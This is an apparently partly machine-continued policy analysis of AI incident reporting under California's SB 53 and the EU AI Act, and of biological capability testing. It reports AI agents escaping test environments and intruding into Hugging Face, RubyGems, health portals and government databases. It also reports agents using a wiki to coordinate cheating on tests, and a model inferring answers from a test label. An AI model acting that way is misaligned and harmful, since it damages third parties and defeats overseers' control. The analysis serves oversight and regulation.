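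In February, a watchdog group made the first public accusation under SB 53, claiming that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first model OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, the internal system it uses to decide on releases. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53. The company said that its framework was ambiguously worded and that it had meant a statement in the model's safety report to clarify it. The state justice department would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The dispute shows a weakness in making companies' own promises binding, because a company can write an unclear promise and later explain what it meant.

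On November 16 California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, but under older and more general laws, for violating the Unfair Competition Law and creating a public nuisance. Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its safety practices. The complaint describes further intrusions by OpenAI's agents, including into foreign government databases that held sensitive health information.

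According to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Bonta announced an investigation in September and served a subpoena on September 30. He says OpenAI still handed over mostly public information, its own blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents.

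The gap of more than 50 incidents calls for some caution, because some may have been minor or might never have met SB 53's definition, and OpenAI might have reported a few to Cal OES in confidence. But Bonta writes that the true extent of the problem is unknown because of OpenAI's lack of transparency. It would be surprising for him to write this if another state office already had full accounts. The most informative number about loss of control at OpenAI seems to have come from an investigation, after Hugging Face had exposed one incident.

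OpenAI told NPR that the suit appeared to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. It told the Associated Press that since the breach it had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying misbehaving agents. Its complaint about being singled out has some merit, since Anthropic and Meta have reported similar problems. Bonta said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. A rival that has kept quiet about its own incidents may conclude from the suit that silence was wise, although Bonta accuses OpenAI of disclosing too little.

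The Unfair Competition Law carries a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once against each of the two OpenAI entities being sued, the penalty would be $400,000, less than the maximum fine for a single breach of SB 53. The court could count violations differently, for instance by the number of misleading statements. The other remedies Bonta wants could hurt OpenAI much more. They include orders to change how it works and to give up profits from the alleged violations. To collect SB 53's larger fines per violation, the state would have to show that an incident met the disputed definition or that OpenAI broke another part of the act.

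These events bear out an earlier criticism. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) warned that the law had no systematic way to check whether companies comply, so enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. LaRoche adds that the state laws do not specify what investigation should follow an incident or what evidence a developer must keep. If a company has deleted the records of what its agents did, a subpoena can't recover them.

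### The defence of "trust but verify"

The fullest defence of California's approach, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), appeared six days before the lawsuit. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published it to guide the state in putting SB 53 into practice. Its title comes from a phrase in the California report by Bommasani and colleagues. Scott Singer, the lead writer of the Carnegie report, also helped write the California report, so this is partly a defence of an idea by people who developed it. Another of the Carnegie writers now works at Cal OES, and a third now works at Anthropic.

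Like the earlier report, it defends disclosure as a way to gather evidence for later rules. Companies hold much of the expertise that a legislature would need to write detailed rules now, so SB 53 lets them design their own methods of managing risk if they disclose the evidence behind those methods. Government bodies then verify what companies claim.

Ziosi and colleagues accept that the law is only a first step and name three things California must improve. It needs a stronger evaluation system, which in practice means enough competent people outside the companies to test models and check claims. It must make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. It must also prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI fully automates AI research and capabilities might grow extremely quickly.

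The first two weaknesses affect the core of the approach. If the state trusts developers' reports without verifying them, disclosure is in effect voluntary, apart from some paperwork, and SB 53 gave California few means of verifying them in its first year. The third weakness makes the quarterly summaries more important, because a developer whose models were improving themselves could go through several generations internally between summaries.

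These problems count more against the present law than against the basic argument. Lawmakers learned from the breach that a definition based on injury and deception can miss an attack by hundreds of AI agents, and they can rewrite the definition without deciding in advance how developers should build sandboxes. But lawmakers can learn this way only if evidence reaches them, and in this case most of it came from Hugging Face, OpenAI's voluntary statements and a subpoena.

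On September 4 the legislators who wrote the three state laws (Wiener, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois) asked the leading companies to negotiate a safety pact among themselves, with independent verification, as KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reported. They said the pact would not replace government action, but they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

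California still has several choices to make, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks must be and how officials should sort incoming reports by urgency. Ziosi and colleagues expect incidents to become more frequent and more serious as models improve. If they are right, a broader definition would bring Cal OES many more reports, and the agency would need staff who can tell a harmless test failure from the first sign of an attack.

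## What the EU AI Act makes developers report

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to at least one regulator, the European Union's AI Office. The EU AI Act applies to companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. For the most capable models, the AI Office can learn about dangers from a notice that the model exists, a report on its risks and safeguards, reports of serious incidents, and the developer's answers to the office's questions.

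Article 55 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) also requires developers to test models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced abilities. Developers must try to provoke dangerous behaviour as part of this testing, and must assess and reduce the risks. Biden's order had no such requirement. A developer that avoids testing breaks the law once the Act applies to its model.

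### Notice of a new model

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the Californian threshold. The developer must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model crosses the threshold or the developer learns that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. Companies can know this before training ends because they reserve computing power well in advance, according to an introductory passage of the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

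The notice only has to show that the model meets the condition. The developer can also argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission may reject that argument. If a developer fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can itself classify the model as posing systemic risk, and a panel of independent scientists can prompt it to do so. The developer may submit the notice while the model is still in training, so the notice can't describe abilities that nobody has measured yet.

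### The Code of Practice

The details of testing and reporting are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted and companies may choose to sign. Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it. xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign. A company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act, and Kodama and Chen note that it may receive more requests for information.

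Signatories send the AI Office a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how they assess and manage risks in general. They must finalize it within four weeks of the notice and at least two weeks before releasing the model, and give the Office an unredacted copy within five business days of finalizing it. In the Framework, a company that sorts a risk into tiers must estimate when it will have a model above the highest tier any of its models has reached. If it expects its next model to be much better at hacking or biology, officials should hear about this before anyone has tested the model. Biden's order required companies to report planned training runs, but not the abilities they expected the models to have.

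The findings go into another document, the Model Report. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that signatories submit it to the AI Office before putting a model on the market, and that it describes the model, the assessment of its risks and the steps taken to reduce them. Unlike California's transparency report, it goes to officials rather than the public, so a developer has less reason to leave out sensitive details.

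The Code also sets standards for how thorough the tests must be. According to Kodama and Chen, evaluators should have enough access to assess the risks, possibly including versions of the model with minimal safeguards, and the Code recommends giving them at least 20 business days with the model before release. Independent outsiders must also test the model, unless the developer can show that it is about as safe as an earlier model, or safer.

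Officials may still hear about a finding late. Suppose a signatory discovers in March that its new model gives novices substantial help with growing a virus, and plans to release the model in September. It doesn't have to submit the Model Report until the release. The company should review its Framework before then if the model's abilities have changed materially, and the AI Office would receive any new version. But the Framework describes procedures, so officials might learn that the company had tightened its safeguards without learning why. If the company cancels the release, it has no Model Report to submit.

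### Deadlines for serious incidents

Article 55(1)(c) requires developers to track and document serious incidents, and to report them and possible remedies "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Kodama and Chen summarise the deadlines the Code sets for these reports.

| What happened | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
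| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| Someone dies | 10 days |
| Serious harm to people's health or fundamental rights, to property or to the environment | 15 days |

The reporting deadline runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. The company must send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists the reports' contents, including a timeline, the harm, the people or organisations affected, the model's role and the root cause.

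California requires little more than a date and a brief summary. A full report under the Code would provide much of the information that Arnold and Llerena said outsiders needed about Hugging Face. Signatories must also keep their records for at least five years, whereas LaRoche criticised the US state laws for not specifying what evidence developers must preserve.

### A definition written for AI systems

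The Act's definition of a serious incident comes from the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that helps decide who gets a job. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition as covering an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

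An AI system is a working product, such as a chatbot, and a general-purpose model is the trained component inside it. Thousands of products may share one model. If a thief copies a model's weights, no system has malfunctioned and nobody has been harmed yet. When a customer's product causes harm, the company that trained the model may never hear of it. To help developers learn of such harm, the Code has signatories watch news reports and incident databases and give customers and users a way to report problems.

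The definition also requires that harm has occurred, so it excludes near misses and findings that a model could help make a weapon. Signatories must consider near misses when they review their own Frameworks, but the duty to report covers only serious incidents.

The Commission's guidelines for general-purpose models fill part of the gap by counting serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, and Measure 9.3 of the Code sets the five-day deadline for reporting them. This makes the EU duty much broader than California's. But the guidelines are only the Commission's reading of the Act, and EU courts may read it differently. The Code applies to companies that sign it. Meta has not signed it, but has found intrusions by its own AI systems. It could argue that it has to report only the four results in the Act itself.

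It is also unclear how bad a breach must be to count as serious. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which was put out for consultation, explains the reporting of serious incidents in more detail, but only for high-risk systems. The EU has since postponed the rules for those systems to December 2027 at the earliest. For general-purpose models, the Commission has published a reporting template.

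Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach under the Act, but that the Act may not cover future incidents. The duty might not apply if an agent escaped a test environment, spent a week on the internet and returned without damaging anything. Officials would want to know about such an incident, but the developer could plausibly say that it had suffered neither a serious breach nor any of the four results.

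### Requests for information since August 2026

The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them by demanding documents, running its own evaluations, ordering corrections and imposing fines, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reported.

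Under Article 91, the Office can request information without waiting for an incident. It can ask for the documents that the Act makes developers keep and anything else it needs to judge whether they comply, but it has to give its reasons and set a deadline. A company can be fined just for giving an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer.

Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales, or $300 million for a developer with sales of $10 billion. In the earlier hypothetical example, where reporting costs the developer $100 million in delay and restrictions, a $300 million fine makes reporting cheaper once the chance of exposure exceeds 25%, compared with 99% under California's maximum fine. The Commission may well impose less than the maximum, so the EU threshold is probably higher than 25%, but the difference between the two laws is still very large.

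By autumn the Commission had sent more than 30 requests on subjects from copyright to security, according to the AFP story *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* in The New Indian Express. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the first went to providers of the most advanced models around the world. These covered outside evaluation, how companies monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

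OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. Both had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered these documents insufficient, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). Officials wanted more detail about the summer's breaches and whether they had affected any organisation based in the EU. An incident report under the Code should identify those affected, so the companies had either left out that information or did not yet have it.

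On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying the Commission had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not yet found that either company broke the Act.

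Critics doubt that the AI Office can do much more with its present staff. It was adding 38 people as enforcement began, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), and AFP put its total staff at around 125. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told AFP that this was nowhere near enough. The Office also has a confidential channel through which whistleblowers could tell it what to ask about. Without their tips, it must guess or start from incidents that are already public.

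Legal powers don't guarantee access to a model either. AFP reported that after the US export controls on Anthropic's models, it took months for the EU to test Mythos, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again. Enforcement also risks a quarrel with the US government. When the Commission announced in July that it was fining Google €890 million under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies.

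### Whether the Act covers models still inside the company

OpenAI and Anthropic could object that the Act doesn't cover the incidents. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except testing in real-world conditions. Its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used only for research before their release. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that legal experts therefore think the Act does not apply to the summer's breaches. Benifei and three other members of the European Parliament have warned that the exemption leaves Europeans unprotected.

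The Commission disagrees. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told AFP that it can enforce the Act from the testing phase onwards if a provider loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market. People familiar with the matter also told Bloomberg that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

The Commission has a reasonable case in the Hugging Face incident. One of the two models OpenAI was testing, GPT-5.6 Sol, belonged to a family whose wide release had been announced earlier that month, so the exemption for unreleased models may not cover it. And once agents are attacking a real company over the internet, it is hard to argue that the test is still confined to a laboratory. The case would be weaker if only an unreleased model had escaped.

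Regnier's argument does not help officials before a model escapes, because a contained model has no effect on the market. A developer might keep its best model inside the company for years and use it to design new models. An introductory passage of the Act suggests that a model used only for internal processes is not on the market if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The developer could therefore argue that it has no obligations to the AI Office.

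Companies that signed the Code have promised more than this. They agreed to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, including before release, and to take account of models they use only internally when they write their Frameworks. But the Model Report is still tied to the release. California's law is stronger here because it requires regular summaries on internal use.

### Hugging Face, RubyGems and the Australian health portal

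OpenAI's agents were involved in several intrusions in 2026, and the company handled them differently. On July 23, two days after OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility for the Hugging Face breach, Regnier confirmed that the company had sent the Commission a notification (EFE, *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*). Officials later said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told them about their incidents before disclosing them publicly (The Indian Express, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*).

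The RubyGems incident happened earlier but became public later. RubyGems is a registry where programmers download Ruby software. Independent researchers say that on May 11, AI agents uploaded hundreds of malicious packages to it and tried to steal users' login details through an unknown flaw, according to Bueno Rebolledo, Thomas and Dey's *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say*. RubyGems stopped accepting new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches*.

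The researchers published their findings on September 11. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used RubyGems, but said they did so to reach the internet for harmless tasks and to collect public information. It said it could not confirm that they had tried to exploit security flaws. A week later, a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*) that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, which had filed no formal report. OpenAI had also not reported that its agents had turned a German-language wiki into a message board for cheating on tests.

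Less is known about the Australian case. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a post on a blog about AI agents, mentions access to a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, among the episodes involving OpenAI's agents. OpenAI has not said whether it reported this breach to the AI Office.

One explanation for the difference is that OpenAI reported the attack on Hugging Face because its role was likely to come out. Hugging Face had already detected and announced that attack, whereas nobody outside OpenAI had publicly connected the company to the attack on RubyGems until the researchers did so in September. This fits the economic models of reporting, in which a company is more willing to report if it expects exposure anyway.

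Euractiv suggests another explanation, that OpenAI interprets "serious incident" narrowly. The Hugging Face breach appears to be the worst of OpenAI's known incidents, and the RubyGems incident may not have been serious enough to report if the agents did only what OpenAI says they did. The four-day suspension and the 500 malicious files make that hard to accept, but the Act does not clearly set the threshold for a serious incident.

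OpenAI may also have been unaware that its agents were involved. Nobody has established when it first linked them to the RubyGems incident, and the time limit for reporting starts only when a company becomes aware of its model's involvement. If OpenAI learned of it from the researchers on September 11, the five-day limit for a serious cybersecurity breach had passed when Euractiv published its story, but the 15-day limit for serious harm to property had not. If it had known since May, it was late under any reading of the rules that treats the incident as serious.

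Anthropic's behaviour fits the first explanation less well. After the Hugging Face breach, it reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three in which Claude models had got into other organisations' systems. It then told the Commission and the public, although it could have chosen not to look in the first place. It may have expected others to find the intrusions eventually, or wanted to look more open than OpenAI.

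The Act may have contributed to OpenAI's July report, since the company notified EU officials of an event that California's law arguably did not cover, and did so before the Commission had any power to fine. But OpenAI was about to tell the public anyway, so it gave up little by telling officials first. Its silence on the RubyGems attack is clearer evidence that a legal duty does not guarantee a report, though that attack happened almost three months before fines became possible. The AI Office will be better able to judge the Act's effect when a developer reports something serious that no victim or researcher has noticed.

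### What happens after a company reports

The Code states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and the Commission has said the same about its reporting template, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A company can therefore report before it is sure what went wrong without conceding that it broke the law. This is weaker than a safe harbour, because the facts in the report can still lead officials to open an investigation, and the rule does not reduce any fine that follows.

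OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the Commission in July, and both may face formal investigations. Another developer could conclude that reporting makes an investigation more likely, although both companies had also disclosed their breaches publicly, which would probably have drawn the AI Office's attention anyway.

The Act requires officials to keep companies' submissions confidential. Under Article 78(5), the Commission and EU governments may share confidential information with non-EU regulators where necessary, under agreements that ensure adequate confidentiality. Sharing is optional, so a report to the Commission does not automatically reach the US or Australian government.

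On Regnier's reading, the Commission can act on a loss of control during testing if it affects the EU's internal market, and the break-in at the Australian health portal might not. If OpenAI reported the break-in to Brussels anyway, EU officials would have little direct interest in the victims, while Australian officials might need the information urgently. The AI Office could share the information with them only if a suitable agreement was already in place.

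## Biological capabilities: what developers find and whom they must tell

Hugging Face could see that someone had broken into its systems, but nobody has yet carried out a biological attack with the help of AI, as Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes. Officials therefore have to judge the biological danger from tests. Developers run most of these tests themselves, and even they find the results hard to interpret.

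### Question sets, expert red-teaming and trials with novices

Developers design most of their tests to find out whether a model could help an untrained person make a known weapon or help experts create a new one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates a model "High" if it could give novices meaningful help with known threats, and "Critical" if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or do all the work without human involvement. Anthropic calls its levels CB-1 and CB-2, for chemical and biological. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, a model reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.

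Question sets are the cheapest kind of test. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about problems in laboratory experiments. Each question has four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one. The 36 expert virologists who tried it averaged 22.1%. In September 2026, OpenAI reported 55.8% for GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic reported 58% for Mythos 5.1.

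OpenAI used this test and three others to decide whether Astra was High. Astra passed the threshold on three of the four, but OpenAI may retire two of those three because they may no longer separate stronger models from weaker ones. On the fourth, which asks about errors in published laboratory protocols, Astra scored 41%, below the threshold of 54%. About one in five of the scientists OpenAI tested would beat that threshold.

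Newer tests give the model a task to complete. For SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, evaluators asked the model to rebuild published biological AI tools from the scientific papers describing them. Its versions reached, on average, 82% of the original tools' performance.

In expert red-teaming, specialists work with a model, usually one without safeguards, and rate how much it helps. Anthropic's scale runs from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (insights that only a few world-leading experts could provide). Biologists gave Mythos 5.1 a median score of 2, which means it saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0.

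Anthropic also ran a defensive exercise. Five biologists, each paired with a specialist in using AI models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. The graders could not reliably tell the plans of plant-disease specialists from those of general microbiologists.

An uplift trial compares people who have an AI model with people who don't. In 2025, Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had Claude without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists no such trial for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI.

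The mix of tests varies by company. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) found that automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Outsiders can interpret those scores because the most common sets come with public descriptions and sample questions. They know much less about the other tests. For instance, Anthropic set one threshold in its trial at five times the internet-only group's score of 25%. That implies a score of 125%, but Anthropic did not say whether scores could exceed 100%.

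### Why hacking results are easier to interpret

To test Astra's hacking skills, OpenAI told it to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used web browser. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a version that turned out to lack some protections. It needed another 12 hours to break the official release. Because the target was real software, nobody had to estimate whether the attack would work in real life. OpenAI rated the model Critical for cybersecurity.

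No responsible developer would run the equivalent biological test, so testers use harmless stand-ins. To check whether Astra was Critical in biology, OpenAI gave it four prediction tasks, such as estimating how small changes to a well-studied human protein would affect its function. Astra stayed below the threshold on all four. OpenAI called these thresholds preliminary and expects to revise them as it learns more. It based three of them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

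Ho and Berg argue that a poor score on a question set is good evidence that a model adds little biological risk, but that a high score is ambiguous. Even a poor score can be misleading if the test is faulty. OpenAI retired one biological test partly because some versions of the model had inferred the number of correct answers from a label in the test software.

Two studies published in February 2026 show how much answering questions can differ from laboratory work. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that novices using AI scored 28% on SecureBio's virology test in a study by the research division of Scale AI, an American company. Experts averaged 22%, and recent models alone scored between 55% and 61%. In the other study, the non-profit Active Site asked 153 people with minimal biology experience to perform laboratory tasks relevant to producing a virus. Four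 participants with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five who had only the internet. Joe Torres, who helped run the trial, said the models often gave plausible but wrong answers.

Active Site's result is the best evidence that high scores have overstated the danger. But the trial had only nine successes in total, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. It also used models from mid-2025, and by the time a trial this slow is finished, developers will usually have replaced the models it tested.

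Sceptics also point out that an attacker would need manual skill and a well-equipped laboratory, and most tests barely cover either. Ho and Berg accept this but think the risk is still plausible, partly because many people already have access to laboratories. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that the simplest forms of misuse require only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is weak protection. They work at SecureBio, which sells biological testing to governments, but they also have years of laboratory experience.

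### How refusals can hide a capability

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous questions, and a refusal is scored as wrong unless the tester corrects for it. Astra scored 63% on 60 questions about practical laboratory know-how, below OpenAI's threshold of 80%. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct, the score rose to 90%. These percentages correspond to 38 correct answers, 16 refusals and 6 mistakes.

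OpenAI's method gives an upper limit, since the model might have got some of the 16 refused questions wrong. SecureBio leaves refused questions out, which would give 38 out of 44, or 86%. Either correction puts Astra above the threshold. An official who saw only the 63% would conclude that Astra was below it, even though the model probably still had most of the knowledge. Someone could get that knowledge by tricking the model into answering, or by stealing its weights and training the refusals away.

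Refusals also complicate comparisons over time. SecureBio's Bio Capabilities Index combines several tests into a single score for each model. Scores have risen clearly over successive generations, but some newer models score below older ones from the same developer because they refuse more questions.

Testers can get around the problem by using a version of the model that the developer has not trained to refuse. In SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, the version intended for release refused to try to evade the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders. The version without safeguards set a record on the same test, though its method would have been inconvenient in practice. Anthropic found that even its versions without safeguards occasionally refused or underperformed on biology tasks, but it did not think this changed its conclusions.

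Outside evaluators therefore need both versions and enough time to test them. SecureBio had pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 for one week in April 2026, but the EU's Code of Practice recommends at least 20 business days.

### What companies have announced voluntarily

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3. It could no longer clearly rule out that the model could help a novice make a weapon, though it had not shown that the model could do so. Ho and Berg thought the precaution largely justified, although the tests gave no strong evidence of danger. OpenAI and Google also strengthened their safeguards that year for similar reasons. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) reports that between June and August, all three companies and xAI disclosed that their models often outperformed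 human experts in biology.

Other developers published much less. Ho and Berg looked at eight companies in June 2025 and found no information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had run biological evaluations. Anthropic reported ten evaluations for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI reported four for its o3 and o4-mini models, in less detail. Google DeepMind and Meta were even less thorough. Because developers have reasons to test and report less, Ho and Berg suggested that tests by outsiders may deserve more trust.

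Governments learned something new from the 2025 announcements, but they learn less from later ones that repeat the same rating. Anthropic treats its strongest models as having CB-1 capabilities as a precaution, and says it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold if the necessary safeguards are already in place. This makes sense for a company choosing safeguards, but officials also need to know whether a new model is much more helpful than the last one, and both could have the same rating.

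Anthropic's accounts of CB-2 are more informative. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of that level but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help attackers with ample resources. In September it concluded, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 fell short too, because the model had few original ideas and made mistakes only an expert would catch. *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, noted that this judgment relied heavily on evaluations run by people, which outsiders can't easily repeat.

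Companies have also disclosed suspected misuse. In September, Anthropic announced five cases in which it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, pointed out that Anthropic had acted voluntarily and that no legal guardrails existed. Officials learned from the disclosure how some customers had used a model, but not how much the model could have helped them.

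Governments have started to develop their own tests. The EU's AI Office chose a consortium that includes SecureBio (2026) to develop biological evaluations, and CAISI had already given SecureBio a contract for similar work. Britain set up an AI Biosecurity Lab in autumn 2026 with £100 million of public money and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. These efforts make officials less dependent on companies' tests, but officials still need access to the models, and the two companies may provide up to two thirds of the British lab's funding.

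### What GovAI found about reports to the AI Office

In October 2026 the research organisation GovAI published recommendations on biological testing, *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*. It concluded that developers have considerable discretion over how they evaluate and document biological risks and what they tell the AI Office.

GovAI found that developers' methods, human baselines and reporting formats differ too much for easy comparison. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI use the same questions from SecureBio's virology test but set different thresholds. Anthropic considers a score notable if it reaches the experts' average of 22.1%, while OpenAI's threshold is 31%, roughly the score that the top fifth of experts reached. A model that scored 27% would therefore be notable at Anthropic but below OpenAI's threshold.

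Developers also concentrate on the version of a model that the general public uses. GovAI wants more attention to trusted access programmes, which give vetted users a version with fewer restrictions. Anthropic, for example, relaxes its biology safeguards for approved life scientists. A reassuring test of the public version provides little evidence of what someone could do with an approved scientist's account.

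The AI Office also has limited information about how developers monitor new biological findings, report them to senior staff and respond to them, before and after release. A company could send the Office a thorough report at launch and discover a month later that its safeguards worked less well than it thought.

GovAI's nine recommendations for developers include testing the risks of trusted access, setting up post-release monitoring and incident reporting, and reporting how well their safeguards resist misuse. GovAI also wants developers to specify in advance what they will do when a model reaches a given threshold, and to report uplift in a standard format. SecureBio's tests show why developers should report on safeguards. After its limited release, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk biology requests, while the best models refused more than 90%.

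A standard format would make it much easier for officials to compare how dangerous models are. GovAI has some stake in more testing, since it belongs to the consortium developing evaluations for the AI Office, but its criticism fits what companies have published. Some of its recommendations depend on the Office issuing new guidance or revising the Code.

Better reports would still leave out models that the rules don't cover. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, found the Act ambiguous about specialised biological models such as ESM3, which works with proteins. They argued that the makers of such models should have to assess and reduce the risks. Tech Policy Press' *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe’s AI Law* attributed the problem to the Commission's guidelines, whose technical definition of a general-purpose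 model may exclude these models even though biological AI is among the Act's concerns.

### A hypothetical finding

Suppose that on February 1, 2027, a large developer finishes a trial of an unreleased model with 60 novices, who attempt harmless stand-ins for the steps of producing a virus. Twelve of the 30 who have the model succeed, compared with 3 of the 30 who have only the internet. A gap this large would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. The company plans to release the model in the United States and the EU on June 1, and it has signed the EU's Code of Practice. The model exceeds every computing threshold, and it has caused no harm and deceived nobody.

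The table shows what officials would receive, assuming that New York's law, which closely follows California's, imposes the same duties for releases and internal use.

| Law | What happens to the model | What is due, and when | What officials receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal | Released or kept internal | Nothing | Nothing, unless the company volunteers the result or lets CAISI test the model |
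| California | Released | A transparency report by June 1 | A public summary of the risk assessment |
| California | Kept internal | A summary of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule | A confidential summary, which may not mention the trial |
| New York | Released | A similar report by June 1 | Much the same as in California |
| New York | Kept internal | A similar periodic summary | Much the same as in California |
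| EU | Released | A Model Report by June 1 | A confidential account of the tests, the risks and the safeguards |
| EU | Kept internal | No Model Report; possibly a revised Framework, within five business days of the company finalising it | Revised procedures, perhaps without the result that prompted them |

None of these laws requires the company to tell anyone about the trial in February. If it releases the model, the AI Office gets the best account, but may get it 120 days after the finding. In California and New York, a periodic summary would be due before the release, but the company could omit the trial as irrelevant to internal use.

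The voluntary framework that President Trump ordered in June 2026 might let US officials test the model up to 30 days before release, but only if it was also good at hacking. Under Biden's proposed quarterly reports, officials could have received the trial result by May 15, 17 days before release. That is enough time to question the company about its safeguards, though far too little to develop a vaccine.

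The trial's result could also have been less clear. If six people had succeeded with the model and three without it, the company could truthfully report no statistically significant benefit, even though twice as many people had succeeded with it. If companies had to report "substantial help", it would be unclear whether this result counted. Requiring them to report every completed trial, with the numbers for each group, would leave that judgement to officials.

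### Export rules on biological information

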